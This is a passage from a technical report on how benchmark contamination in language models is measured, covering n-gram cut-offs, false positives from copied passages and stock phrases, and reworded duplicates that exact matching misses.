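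Other models show the same pattern on HellaSwag. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) sorted benchmark items by whether they had word-for-word matches in Common Crawl, then tested more than 20 models. Most of them scored higher on the contaminated items of HellaSwag and of ARC, a set of school science questions. The higher scores could be explained by the contaminated items being easier, or by all the models having trained on the same web pages.

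Models that have never seen a benchmark would be a better comparison, because they would show how difficult the items are without contamination, but such models are hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) looked for models whose training data ended before a benchmark was released. In a set of 12 models, it found none for nine of the 11 benchmarks. A larger set of 69 models contained a few, but they were old and too much weaker than the others for a fair comparison. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, even the direction of the estimated effect depended on how the items were averaged. The estimate became stable only with a benchmark released in the middle of the models' training cut-offs, because the exposed and unexposed models then had similar abilities.

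Researchers usually estimate an item's difficulty from the scores of other models. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that matching items by difficulty therefore assumes those models are uncontaminated. If they have memorised the same items, the items look easy, and the matching removes the effect it was meant to reveal.

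## What changes between a 20 and an 80 percent cut-off

Touvron and colleagues wanted a clean group with almost no contaminated items and a dirty group with almost only contaminated items. This explains why their cut-offs are far apart, but not why they are 20 and 80 percent rather than, for example, 10 and 90. Researchers who want to label every item as either contaminated or not must also decide how to classify the items between the cut-offs. Their choice affects both the share of a benchmark that counts as contaminated and the estimated effect of contamination on the score. As in the previous section, calculations without a named source are original to this report.

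### One match in short and long items

An item's contamination percentage depends on its length. A single ten-token match covers 83 percent of a 12-token item, which makes it dirty. The same match covers 20 percent of a 50-token item, which puts it just outside the clean group, and 5 percent of a 200-token item, which stays clean.

In general, a run of m tokens makes an item dirty if the item has at most m/0.8 = 1.25m tokens, and not clean if it has at most m/0.2 = 5m tokens. No match can be shorter than the minimum match length L, so for items up to a certain length a single match always decides the label:

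| L | One match always makes an item dirty up to | One match always makes an item not clean up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 tokens | 50 tokens |
| 20 | 25 tokens | 100 tokens |
| 30 | 37 tokens | 150 tokens |
| 40 | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
| 50 | 62 tokens | 250 tokens |

The published Llama 2 results use L = 40 for HellaSwag and L = 50 for MMLU. An item with a match can therefore be clean only if it is longer than 200 tokens in HellaSwag or 250 in MMLU, and clean items with a match seem to be rare. Clean HellaSwag items have 0 percent marked tokens on average, and clean MMLU items have 0.02 percent. Among the 11,862 clean MMLU questions, one or two dozen with 10 to 20 percent marked tokens would be enough to produce that average. In these results, the 20 percent cut-off mainly separates items that have a long match from items that have none, and a 10 percent cut-off would have given almost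 the same groups.

The exact cut-off matters more at L = 10, where a common ten-token phrase makes a 45-token question not clean but leaves a 60-token question clean.

An item's length also includes anything else in the prompt, such as solved examples. If a 100-token question appears in full in the training data but comes with 400 tokens of examples that match nothing, only 20 percent of the item's tokens are marked, and with slightly longer examples it would count as clean. The dirty MMLU questions have 94 percent marked tokens on average, so Touvron and colleagues probably left such examples out of the MMLU search.

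### A copied passage and a copied answer

The cut-offs can wrongly label reading-comprehension items as clean or dirty, because these items combine a long text with a short question. Take a 300-token passage followed by a question and answer totalling 20 tokens. If the training data contain only the passage, 300 of the 320 tokens are marked, or 94 percent, and the item is dirty. If they contain only the question and answer, 6 percent are marked and the item is clean. Yet the copied question and answer would help a model far more, because they include the solution, while the prompt already includes the passage.

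The same happens whenever the passage is more than four times as long as the question and answer, because the passage then makes up more than 80 percent of the item and the question and answer less than 20 percent. No other cut-off solves the problem, because one low enough to flag the copied answer would also flag every item whose passage is on the web. A higher L makes the problem worse, since a 20-token question and answer cannot contain a run of 30 tokens.

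Separate percentages for the passage and for the question and answer would distinguish the two cases. *Infini-gram mini* partly does this by searching only one part of each item, which is the passage in reading comprehension and the question in most other benchmarks. It classifies 40 percent of a sample of SQuAD items as dirty in DCLM-baseline, the web dataset released with *DataComp-LM*. This percentage measures how many passages are on the web, so it isn't enough to tell how many of the questions are there too.

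### How Llama 2 scored between the cut-offs

Touvron and colleagues do not report a separate score for items with 20 to 80 percent marked tokens, but it can be calculated by subtracting the dirty items from the "not clean" ones. On HellaSwag, the 70B model correctly answered 89.5 percent of the 2,651 "not clean" items, or about 2,373, and 92.2 percent of the 848 dirty items, or about 782. That leaves 1,803 items in between, of which the model answered about 1,591, or 88 percent, correctly.

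The table gives the calculated scores as whole numbers, next to the published scores. The last row is also calculated, by subtracting the humanities questions from MMLU as a whole. Rounding in the published figures could change the calculated scores by about half a point.

| Benchmark and model | Clean | In between | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 70B | 80.0 (7,391 items) | 88 (1,803) | 92.2 (848) |
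| HellaSwag, 7B | 70.5 (7,391) | 80 (1,803) | 83.7 (848) |
| MMLU-Overall, 70B | 68.0 (11,862) | 62 (644) | 78.2 (1,536) |
| MMLU-Humanities, 70B | 62.2 (3,996) | 74 (189) | 85.8 (520) |
| MMLU without humanities, 70B | 71 (7,866) | 57 (455) | 74 (1,016) |

On HellaSwag, items with 20 to 80 percent of their tokens marked score much more like the dirty items than like the clean ones. If contamination explains their high scores, the 80 percent cut-off misses more than two thirds of the affected items. On MMLU, items in this range score about 6 points lower than the clean ones, so a 20 percent cut-off flags 644 more questions that show no sign of an advantage. Items in this range average 59 percent marked tokens on HellaSwag and 62 percent on MMLU, so similar percentages can go with higher scores than the clean items on one benchmark and lower scores on another.

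MMLU results also differ greatly between subjects, which the average doesn't show. In the humanities, the in-between questions score 74 percent, about halfway between the clean and dirty ones. In the other subjects they score 57 percent, 14 points below the clean questions. Overlap with the training data is unlikely to make a model that much worse, so these questions are probably harder, possibly because they are longer. With at least 50 matched tokens and less than 80 percent marked, in-between questions must have at least 63 tokens, whereas the clean group includes all the short questions. Long questions in science or medicine may require several steps of reasoning.

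If so, the groups can differ in difficulty by 14 points or more, which is as large as most of the gaps the analysis attributes to contamination. It also means that a low score does not rule out an advantage, because the model might have scored only 50 percent on these questions without the overlap.

### Two estimates of the same inflation

The cut-off also changes the estimated inflation, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the unflagged items (the clean ones at 20 percent, the not dirty ones at 80 percent). For the 70B model, this gives:

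| Benchmark | Flagged at 20 percent | Estimated inflation | Flagged at 80 percent | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 26.4% of items | 2.5 points | 8.4% of items | 0.9 points |
| MMLU-Overall | 15.5% of items | 0.9 points | 10.9% of items | 1.2 points |

HellaSwag appears to be inflated almost three times as much as MMLU with the 20 percent cut-off, but slightly less than MMLU with the 80 percent cut-off.

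The reason is that the estimate combines two quantities. If a share f of the items is flagged, and the flagged and unflagged items have average scores F and U, the whole benchmark's score is fF + (1 − f)U. Subtracting U gives

estimated inflation = f × (F − U)

On HellaSwag, F − U is similar at the 20 and 80 percent cut-offs (9.5 and 10.6 points). The estimate falls because the 80 percent cut-off flags only a third as many items. On MMLU, the 80 percent cut-off also flags fewer items, but the ones it drops are low-scoring, so F − U rises from 5.5 to 10.5 points. Raising the cut-off therefore increases the estimate whenever the items between the two cut-offs score lower than the clean ones.

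The in-between items are also why HellaSwag and MMLU each come close to failing a different part of Llama 2's test. On HellaSwag, they raise the not dirty group's average towards that of the whole benchmark, so its Z is only −2.27. On MMLU, they lower the not dirty group's average, and it passes with a Z of −2.75, while the clean group only just reaches −2.00.

### Easier items as a rival explanation

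All these estimates assume that the flagged items would be as easy as the rest if they did not overlap with the training data. There is reason to doubt this for HellaSwag, because its items come from two sources. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, report that 67.7 percent of the 10,042 items come from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and 32.3 percent from ActivityNet, a collection of video descriptions. They tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the WikiHow items generally easier for all of them.

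One possible reason is the quality of the wrong answers, which an early language model wrote. Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check every item, and it flagged at least one nonsensical wrong answer in 93.3 percent of the WikiHow items and 67.8 percent of the ActivityNet items. A model can rule out such answers without having seen the item before. The exact percentages are uncertain, because two human annotators who checked 100 items for the same problem agreed with each other only 40 percent of the time.

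Most of the flagged items probably come from WikiHow, though Chizhov and colleagues did not check which items overlap with training data. WikiHow's guides are public web pages, and its answer options are generally longer than ActivityNet's, which makes a 40-token match more likely.

For a difference in difficulty to explain Llama 2's result on its own, the 70B model would have to score roughly 22 points lower on ActivityNet items than on WikiHow items. This assumes that all 2,651 not clean items come from WikiHow and that contamination had no effect. The model would then score 89.5 percent on every group of WikiHow items, including the 4,148 clean ones, and would have to score about 68 percent on the 3,243 ActivityNet items for the clean group to average 80.0 percent. A smaller difference would explain only part of the gap, and would not explain why the model scores 4 points higher on dirty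 items than on in-between ones if both come mainly from WikiHow. Comparing clean and dirty items within WikiHow would remove this doubt, but Touvron and colleagues did not publish scores by source.

### How many items the choice affects

The number of items between the cut-offs varies greatly across benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* reports these items as a separate "suspicious" group, so its counts give the share of items that each cut-off would flag. It applies the cut-offs to 50-character substrings, not tokens.

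| Benchmark | Web text searched | Flagged at 20 percent | Flagged at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | DCLM-baseline | 41.0% | 40.1% |
| MMLU | DCLM-baseline | 41.9% | 27.7% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | DCLM-baseline | 56.0% | 18.4% |
| HellaSwag | DCLM-baseline | 34.1% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | 21.4% | 0% |

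The choice of cut-off hardly matters for SQuAD, because nearly every passage is either on the web almost in full or not there at all. For HellaSwag, a third of the benchmark counts as contaminated at a 20 percent cut-off, and none of it does at 80 percent.

An item in the middle range may be a complete copy with small changes rather than a partial copy, because the search is exact and case-sensitive. Suppose a text has 50 words of five letters each. It contains 42 substrings of 50 characters that start at the beginning of a word, and changing one letter in the middle of the text breaks eight or nine of them. Two such changes, far enough apart, reduce the score from 100 to about 60 percent. Llama 2's skipgram budget would usually allow both differences, provided that ten matching tokens come first.

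Overlap can also be so common that neither 20 nor 80 percent is a useful cut-off. When Jiang and colleagues applied Llama 2's groups to CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles to summarise, they used 15-grams and raised the cut-offs to 75 and 85 percent. Even so, on average, 72.5 percent of the tokens in their "clean" articles were marked. Of the 11,490 articles, 8,499 fell between the two cut-offs, so moving the cut-offs by a few points could have put thousands of them in a different group.

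### Both cut-offs on one set of tasks

*DataComp-LM* applied both cut-offs to a wide range of tasks. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline and searched this dataset for runs of ten or more tokens that also occur in their benchmarks. For each task, they compared the model's score on all items with its scores on the "not dirty" items and on the clean items.

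With the 80 percent cut-off, the differences in score were minimal. Many items in SQuAD and in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, were dirty, but the model did slightly better on the clean ones. With the 20 percent cut-off, the differences were also small for most tasks, including MMLU, but the model scored clearly lower on the clean items in HellaSwag.

A small difference alone would be weak evidence, since f × (F − U) is also small when few items are flagged. The developers also plotted the differences against the share of flagged items. If the model scored higher on dirty items by a similar amount in every task, for example 10 points, the difference would grow with that share, from 1 point where a tenth of the items are dirty to 5 points where half are. With the 80 percent cut-off, the developers found no clear relationship. This is evidence against a large, uniform advantage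 on dirty items, but an advantage in a few tasks could be hard to see in such a plot.

HellaSwag shows the same pattern for two models trained on different datasets, with a larger effect at the 20 percent cut-off than at 80 percent. Both datasets come largely from the web and may contain the same WikiHow pages, so either memorisation or differences in question difficulty could explain the pattern. But memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause for the *DataComp-LM* model, because its score did not fall when the developers retrained it without the overlapping HellaSwag text.

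They conclude that a correct threshold is hard to identify, because 20 percent may produce many false positives and 80 percent may be too high to catch every contaminated item. Later work at Meta replaced the fixed cut-offs with a separate threshold for each benchmark, as in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, or for each combination of model and benchmark. For the Llama 1 models, Singh and colleagues arrived at thresholds of 24 to 26 percent for HellaSwag and 8 to 9 percent for MMLU, though they measured overlap differently on the two benchmarks.

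## Overlap that is flagged but gives no advantage

A flagged item is a false positive if the overlap gives no unfair advantage, which depends partly on the model. With their most lenient settings, Singh and colleagues could flag up to about 90 percent of the items in GSM8K and two other mathematics and programming benchmarks. The Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, gained nothing measurable from this overlap, while some Llama 1 models, trained on other data, did gain. Singh and colleagues' method treats the Pythia matches as false positives, but they concede that the Pythia models may have lacked the capacity to memorise the items.

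Most other false positives come from the kind of text that matches, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Passages copied without their questions

Reading-comprehension benchmarks are especially prone to false positives because their makers often take passages from the web and write new questions about them. Brown and colleagues flagged more than 90 percent of the items in DROP, SQuAD and QuAC (a set of questions asked in conversation about a text). They inspected some of the matches, and in each one GPT-3's training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. For DROP, they report that this was true of every matching document. Because the prompt already includes the passage, they did not consider it cheating for the model to have seen it in training.

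| Benchmark | Flagged items | F1 on flagged items | Unflagged items | F1 on unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 8,898 | 37.0 | 638 | 29.5 |
| SQuAD (version 2) | 11,136 | 69.9 | 737 | 68.4 |
| QuAC | 7,315 | 44.3 | 38 | 54.1 |

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has the same problem. *GLaM* (2021), which presents a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, follows GPT-3's rule that one shared n-gram flags an item. The rule flagged 3,013 of the 3,270 BoolQ items for the Google model. It flagged 1,955 for GPT-3, which scored 75.8 percent on the flagged items and 76.3 percent on the rest, so the overlap brought no visible benefit.

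*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also attributes its BoolQ matches to passages rather than leaked answers. The overlap was highest in FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational value, which contains many encyclopedic texts. The paper gives the same explanation for MMLU, but it is less convincing there because most MMLU questions have no passage, and other searches have often found the questions together with their answers.

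### What remains after removing the flagged items

Without the flagged items, GPT-3's F1 score on DROP falls from 36.5 to 29.5. Brown and colleagues list this as a relative drop of 21 percent, although the rounded scores give 19. They normally took a drop of more than 1 or 2 percent as a possible sign of memorisation. Here they thought the drop more likely occurred because the few remaining items were a different mix from the flagged ones, since no matching document contained a question or answer. On QuAC, removing the flagged items raises the score by about 10 points, but leaves only 38 items.

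The unflagged part of DROP is also a smaller sample than its 638 questions suggest. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so if all the questions on a copied passage are flagged, the unflagged ones come from only about 40 passages. Miller's clustered standard error of 1.34 points for all 588 passages would grow to about 5 points for 40. Miller's estimate comes from a different model, but it suggests that a 7-point drop could be largely due to chance. In *GLaM*, the rule flagged all but 175 of the 9,536 DROP items, which left even fewer to compare.

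Removing flagged items can make a benchmark harder, as happened with GPT-3's word puzzles. In one anagram task, the search flagged 705 of 10,000 items, and the model solved 76.2 percent of these but 37.4 percent of the others. The matches in such tasks were mostly trivial cases like "kayak = kayak", where there is nothing to unscramble. Removing them lowered the average score, which looked like evidence of contamination. In another task, the model had to remove symbols inserted into words. The search ignored such symbols, so it matched ordinary text and flagged 8,565 of 10,000 items, with no effect on the score.

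If developers measured overlap separately for the passage and for the question and answer, they could keep the reading-comprehension items where only the passage matches the training data. The clean group would then stay much closer to the original benchmark.

### Stock phrases and templates

Word problems often contain everyday phrases that also occur in unrelated texts. Singh and colleagues give the example "to make every square inch of the" from GSM8K. Another, "is to the left of the red ball", comes from WorldSense, a synthetic reasoning benchmark. If a benchmark's items come from templates, one such phrase can raise the contamination percentage of many items. Llama 2's minimum of ten tokens excludes most phrases this short, but not longer template sentences.

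But a short match is not always harmless. One GSM8K problem asks how many wheels are needed for 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The longest match in Llama 1's training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by 84 instead of 57. The two larger Llama 1 models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think this match is unlikely to be a false positive, perhaps because the combination is unusual enough to suggest a variant of the same problem. But larger models are also better at arithmetic, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from single items.

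*MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a training dataset built mainly from permissively licensed text, tries to remove stock text before the search. Its developers first delete very common words, so that each 13-gram contains more informative words and spans a longer stretch of the original. They then filter out boilerplate, exam instructions and formatting. Finally, they discard every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split, the part published for training models. This removes templates, which appear in both splits, and keeps the wording specific to the test items. But it also prevents the search from finding any question that the benchmark's makers accidentally put in both splits.

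### Fragments and much-quoted text

Unrelated fragments can also add up to a large overlap. Singh and colleagues illustrate different kinds of match with a HellaSwag item about a man sitting on rocks with a pocket knife. In the correct continuation, he takes a small stone from a river and smashes it on another. Three of their matches are "holding a pocket knife while", "in the wilderness. Then he takes a small stone" and "a small stone from the flowing river". If a search counted all three, they would cover 18 of the item's 31 words, or 58 percent, even if each came from a different document. Counting only the longest match would give 9 words, or 29 percent.

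On HellaSwag, though, even unrelated fragments may raise a model's score. Evaluators often score this benchmark by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations. A familiar phrase in the correct continuation may raise its probability even if the model has never seen the item. Singh and colleagues found some evidence for this, since matches in the answer alone predicted higher scores better than matches anywhere in the item did. They are unsure whether to count this as contamination or as a weakness of the scoring method.

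Legal boilerplate and famous quotations cause false positives because they can produce long matches unrelated to the benchmark. GPT-3's training filter skipped text found in more than ten documents, but the later contamination analysis had no such limit, so a well-known quotation could still flag an item.

Giving common phrases less weight is more gradual than a fixed limit. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes small language models for devices such as robots, weights 5-grams by inverse document frequency. In the usual formula, the weight is log(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the phrase. Among a million documents, a phrase found in only one has a weight of 13.8, and one found in 100,000 has a weight of 2.3. A test question copied onto many websites also loses weight, but much less than a common legal phrase.

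### Questions found without their answers

In *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin measured how often web pages contain questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the correct answers. They searched Bing for each question together with its correct answer, leaving out the other options. They then checked whether the Common Crawl index listed the pages they found, which avoided searching the full archive. An item counted as contaminated if a page scored above 0.75 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that tolerates small insertions and different word forms. The search covered October 2020 to October 2023.

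| Benchmark | Items | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder questions) | 1,172 | 53 (4.5%) | 283 (24.1%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3 (0.2%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 0 | 14 (1.1%) |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 1,346 | 69 (5.1%) | 547 (40.6%) |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 46 (under 0.5%) | 1,201 (12.0%) |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 678 (4.8%) | 3,399 (24.3%) |

The method probably undercounts pages that contain only the question. The search text included the answer, so a page without the answer could reach the cut-off only if the answer was a small part of that text. This may be why HellaSwag, whose answers are long, has so few question-only matches.

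Li and colleagues found that models generally scored higher when the answer was also online. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B got 68.8 percent of the clean items right, 56.7 percent of the items with only the question online, and 71.6 percent of the items with both the question and the answer online. All ten Llama models they compared scored lower on the question-only items than on the clean ones. Seeing a question is unlikely to make a model worse at answering it, so these items were probably harder. In the humanities, though, the 70B model scored 8.5 points higher on question-only items than on clean ones, while in science and technology it scored 11.8 points lower.

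On ARC, seven of the ten models did better on question-only items than on clean ones. However, all the question-only scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that there were only 24 such items and that one question changes the score by about 4 points. The HellaSwag results are inconsistent. Llama 2 70B scored 7.3 points higher on items with answers than on clean items in one set of results, but 1.5 points lower in another. The comparison therefore supports treating the two kinds of match separately, but is weak evidence for how much either raises scores.

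*Infini-gram mini* used a language model to sort its dirty items by what the matching documents contained:

| Matching document contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the benchmark's format | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
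| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The unrelated matches came from very short questions. For example, the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also appeared in a scrap of dialogue on the web.

The share of dirty items counted as matches with both question and answer is probably too high for DCLM-baseline. Passages from SQuAD and CoQA make up about 29 percent of its dirty items, but only about 17 percent of them all fall outside this category, so many copied passages must have been counted in it. SQuAD answers are phrases from the passage, so a page can contain the answer without the question. A judge that looks only for the answer text would wrongly count such a page as containing both.

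Two newer methods examine the question and answer separately. *IronLLM* flags an item if its contamination score reaches 0.8 or the overlap of the answer alone reaches 0.5, and its developers check borderline cases by hand. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives a language model the question, the correct answer and possible source texts. The model checks whether a source contains the question with its answer, the question alone, or only information from which the answer can be worked out. The last category needs care because it also covers ordinary encyclopedia articles that state the relevant fact, and learning facts from such articles is part of what knowledge benchmarks are meant to test.

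### Whether a seen passage still helps

A model may still benefit from having seen a passage without its questions. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, training on the SQuAD passages alone produced about 30 percent of the gain from training on passages, questions and answers together. For CNN/Daily Mail, adding only the articles to the training data raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 16.4 to 17.9, and adding both articles and reference summaries raised it to 19.5. But an automatic rating of the generated summaries' coherence fell slightly with the articles alone. These models were very small and scored low, so a large model that already reads well may gain less from a familiar passage.

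The evidence from translation is also mixed. Brown and colleagues flagged 25 percent of a German-English test set, but the matches they inspected were mostly snippets of news, and none included a translation. GPT-3 still scored 47.4 BLEU on the flagged sentences and 40.8 on the others. In controlled experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, training on only one side of a translation did not consistently raise scores, so some of GPT-3's 6.6-point gap may come from the flagged sentences being easier.

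Researchers also disagree about whether such a benefit is unfair. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count a leak as contamination only if it gives a signal about the correct answer. They generally exclude test inputs seen without answers, though they expect these to improve scores by making the model more familiar with that kind of text. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large suggest that familiarity matters. On three summarisation datasets, further training on the test set usually helped no more than further training on other examples from the same dataset.

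Palavalli and colleagues make an exception for benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts a text. In these benchmarks, the passage is the answer, so a copy of it in the training data is contamination even if no question comes with it.

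## Contamination that exact matching misses

One test question in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, reads "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The benchmark's own training split contains "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81, so a model that has memorised the answer to the training question can give it for the test question. A ten-token search finds no match, because the longest run of words the two questions share is "How many". *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 79 such cases between the MATH training and test splits.

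Lowering the cut-off does not catch contaminated items that share no 10-gram with the training data. Their contamination percentage is zero, the same as for uncontaminated items. Cut-offs of 20 percent and 1 percent both place them in the clean group, while a cut-off of zero would flag the whole benchmark. Researchers can find these items only by changing the search to match shorter n-grams or to compare meaning instead of wording.

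### How a copy loses its ten-token runs

Changing every tenth token is enough to hide a copy, as in the earlier 40-token example, and real rewording usually changes much more. Yang and colleagues reworded a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells the eggs her ducks lay. Their version keeps all the numbers and every step of the calculation, but shares no run longer than four words with the original.

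New names and numbers break up matching runs of text even if the sentences stay similar. A GSM8K test question gives Emil's age and asks for the combined ages of his father and brother. A question in the training split asks the same about Diane, Alex and Allison, with different ages. The longest run the two questions share is "What is the sum of the ages of", which is about nine tokens with the full stop before it. Llama 3's 8-gram rule would find this run, but the run makes up only about a fifth of the test question.

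Exact matching can miss a translation, which shares little with the original except names, numbers and formulas. Reformatting can also hide a copy by changing the tokens without changing the words. If a web page lists the answer options in a different order, the match breaks at the options. Renaming the variables in a computer program also breaks the match.

Matching on 10-grams may miss contamination in very short items. The CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" has about six tokens. A forum post with this question and the correct answer would share fewer than ten tokens with the prompt, unless the post also listed the other options in the same order.

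### What models gain from reworded test items

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a small dataset) on reworded copies of test items to see whether this raised their scores. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each item, and try again if an overlap check still matched the result to the original. For programming tasks, they varied the names, style and method of the solution, or translated it into other programming languages.

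The table gives the percentage of items solved by models with 13 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and model | Before | After training on reworded items | After training on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval at the time, so a much smaller model outscored it after training on text that a 10-gram search would have classified as clean. CodeLlama gained less from solutions in C, but reached 67.1 percent when trained on solutions in five programming languages together.

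These figures show how large the effect can be, but not its typical size. The MMLU models trained on the whole reworded test set 16 times, while a model in pretraining may see a reworded question only once.

### Embedding search and a language model as judge

Yang and colleagues also compared methods for finding the reworded items. For each of three MMLU subjects, they mixed 100 pairs of original and reworded questions with 100 random pairs. The F1 score combines the share of copies a method finds with the share of the pairs it flags that are correct. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the three subjects.

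| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0.82 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, English model | 0.98 to 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.94 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The zeros for 10-gram matching occur partly because the rewording procedure rejects any version that an overlap check still catches. They show that rewording can evade 10-gram matching, but not how often ordinary rewording does.

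An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding search flags a pair of texts if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues found no threshold that suited all subjects. At 0.8, the search can pick out reworded algebra questions but misses many reworded sociology questions. At 0.4, it flags many unrelated algebra questions.

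The LLM decontaminator uses embeddings only to shortlist the k training examples most similar to each test item. GPT-4 then judges whether each example may be a reworded copy of the item. This avoids a similarity threshold, and GPT-4 reads only k examples per test item, however large the training set is. The method's good results come from an easy test, though, because it used random pairs, which are easier to reject than two different questions about the same fact.

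With k set to 1, the method found reworded versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems in a small sample of The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code. It found 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model wrote. Reworded test items can therefore enter a training set by accident when a language model writes the data.

### Texts that models complete after their removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can reproduce a text after every match for it has been deleted from the training data. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598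 passages.

Liu and colleagues then deleted these 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. With only exact copies deleted, the new models still completed up to about 40 percent of the passages word for word. In stricter versions, the researchers deleted every 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the passages. The share of passages completed fell as the run became shorter, to about 1 percent with 5-grams.

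The researchers searched for texts similar to a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one that differed just enough to escape deletion. Most of the passages that survived the strictest filter were simple patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-deletion experiment on another model, notes that many of the memorised texts are software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts circulate in many slightly different versions, so they are especially likely to survive exact deletion. A benchmark item posted on only one or two pages would have fewer near-duplicates.

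In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. For a chosen n, no copy shared an n-gram with its original. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on the copies and tested whether the models could complete the original texts.

Replacing tokens at random positions worked very well. Even the smallest model could complete a text of about 250 tokens after seeing only copies with half the tokens replaced. The replacements fell in different places each time, so the copies together contained the whole text. Randomly changing the case of letters also generally worked, because it gives the same words different tokens. A developer could use either method to train a model on a benchmark and still report no overlap.

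When each copy contained only 25 consecutive tokens of the original text among random tokens, most models could not reconstruct it. This supports treating scattered fragments as weaker evidence of contamination than a nearly complete copy.

### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for reworded benchmark items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording is entirely different or the task is more general. They call contamination by such examples soft contamination.

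Embedding trillions of tokens takes a great deal of computing, and Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, considers it prohibitive. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore searched all the data used after pretraining but only a random 1 percent of the pretraining data. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text, which took two days to embed on eight H100 processors. For two programming benchmarks, they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify up to 100 candidates per test item and dataset as duplicates or not. They then used the larger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs that Flash had classified as duplicates.

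The results differed greatly between benchmarks:

- **MBPP** (short Python exercises): every test item had at least one semantic duplicate.
- **CodeForces** (programming contest problems): 75.9 percent of the problems had at least one.
- **ZebraLogic** (logic puzzles): there were few semantic duplicates, but one dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.
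- **MuSR** (reasoning problems set in short stories): there were none.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard the programming figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed many duplicates that posed a more general or partial version of the task. But false positives raise the figures. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates as duplicates. With 100 independent candidates per problem, a false-positive rate of 1.4 percent after both checks would wrongly flag about 76 percent of the problems.

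The MBPP result is more reliable because the judges accepted about 40 percent of its candidates, far more than judging errors could explain. For 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems, the single closest match was a duplicate. This figure depends on one candidate per problem, so judging errors can account for only a small part of it.

Standard filters caught few of the confirmed pairs. GPT-3's 13-gram rule caught 6.1 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods tested caught 10.9 and 0.6 percent combined. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data for overlap, which may have removed some of the pairs that were easier to detect and made the filters look weaker than they are.

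### Gains on items that were not duplicated

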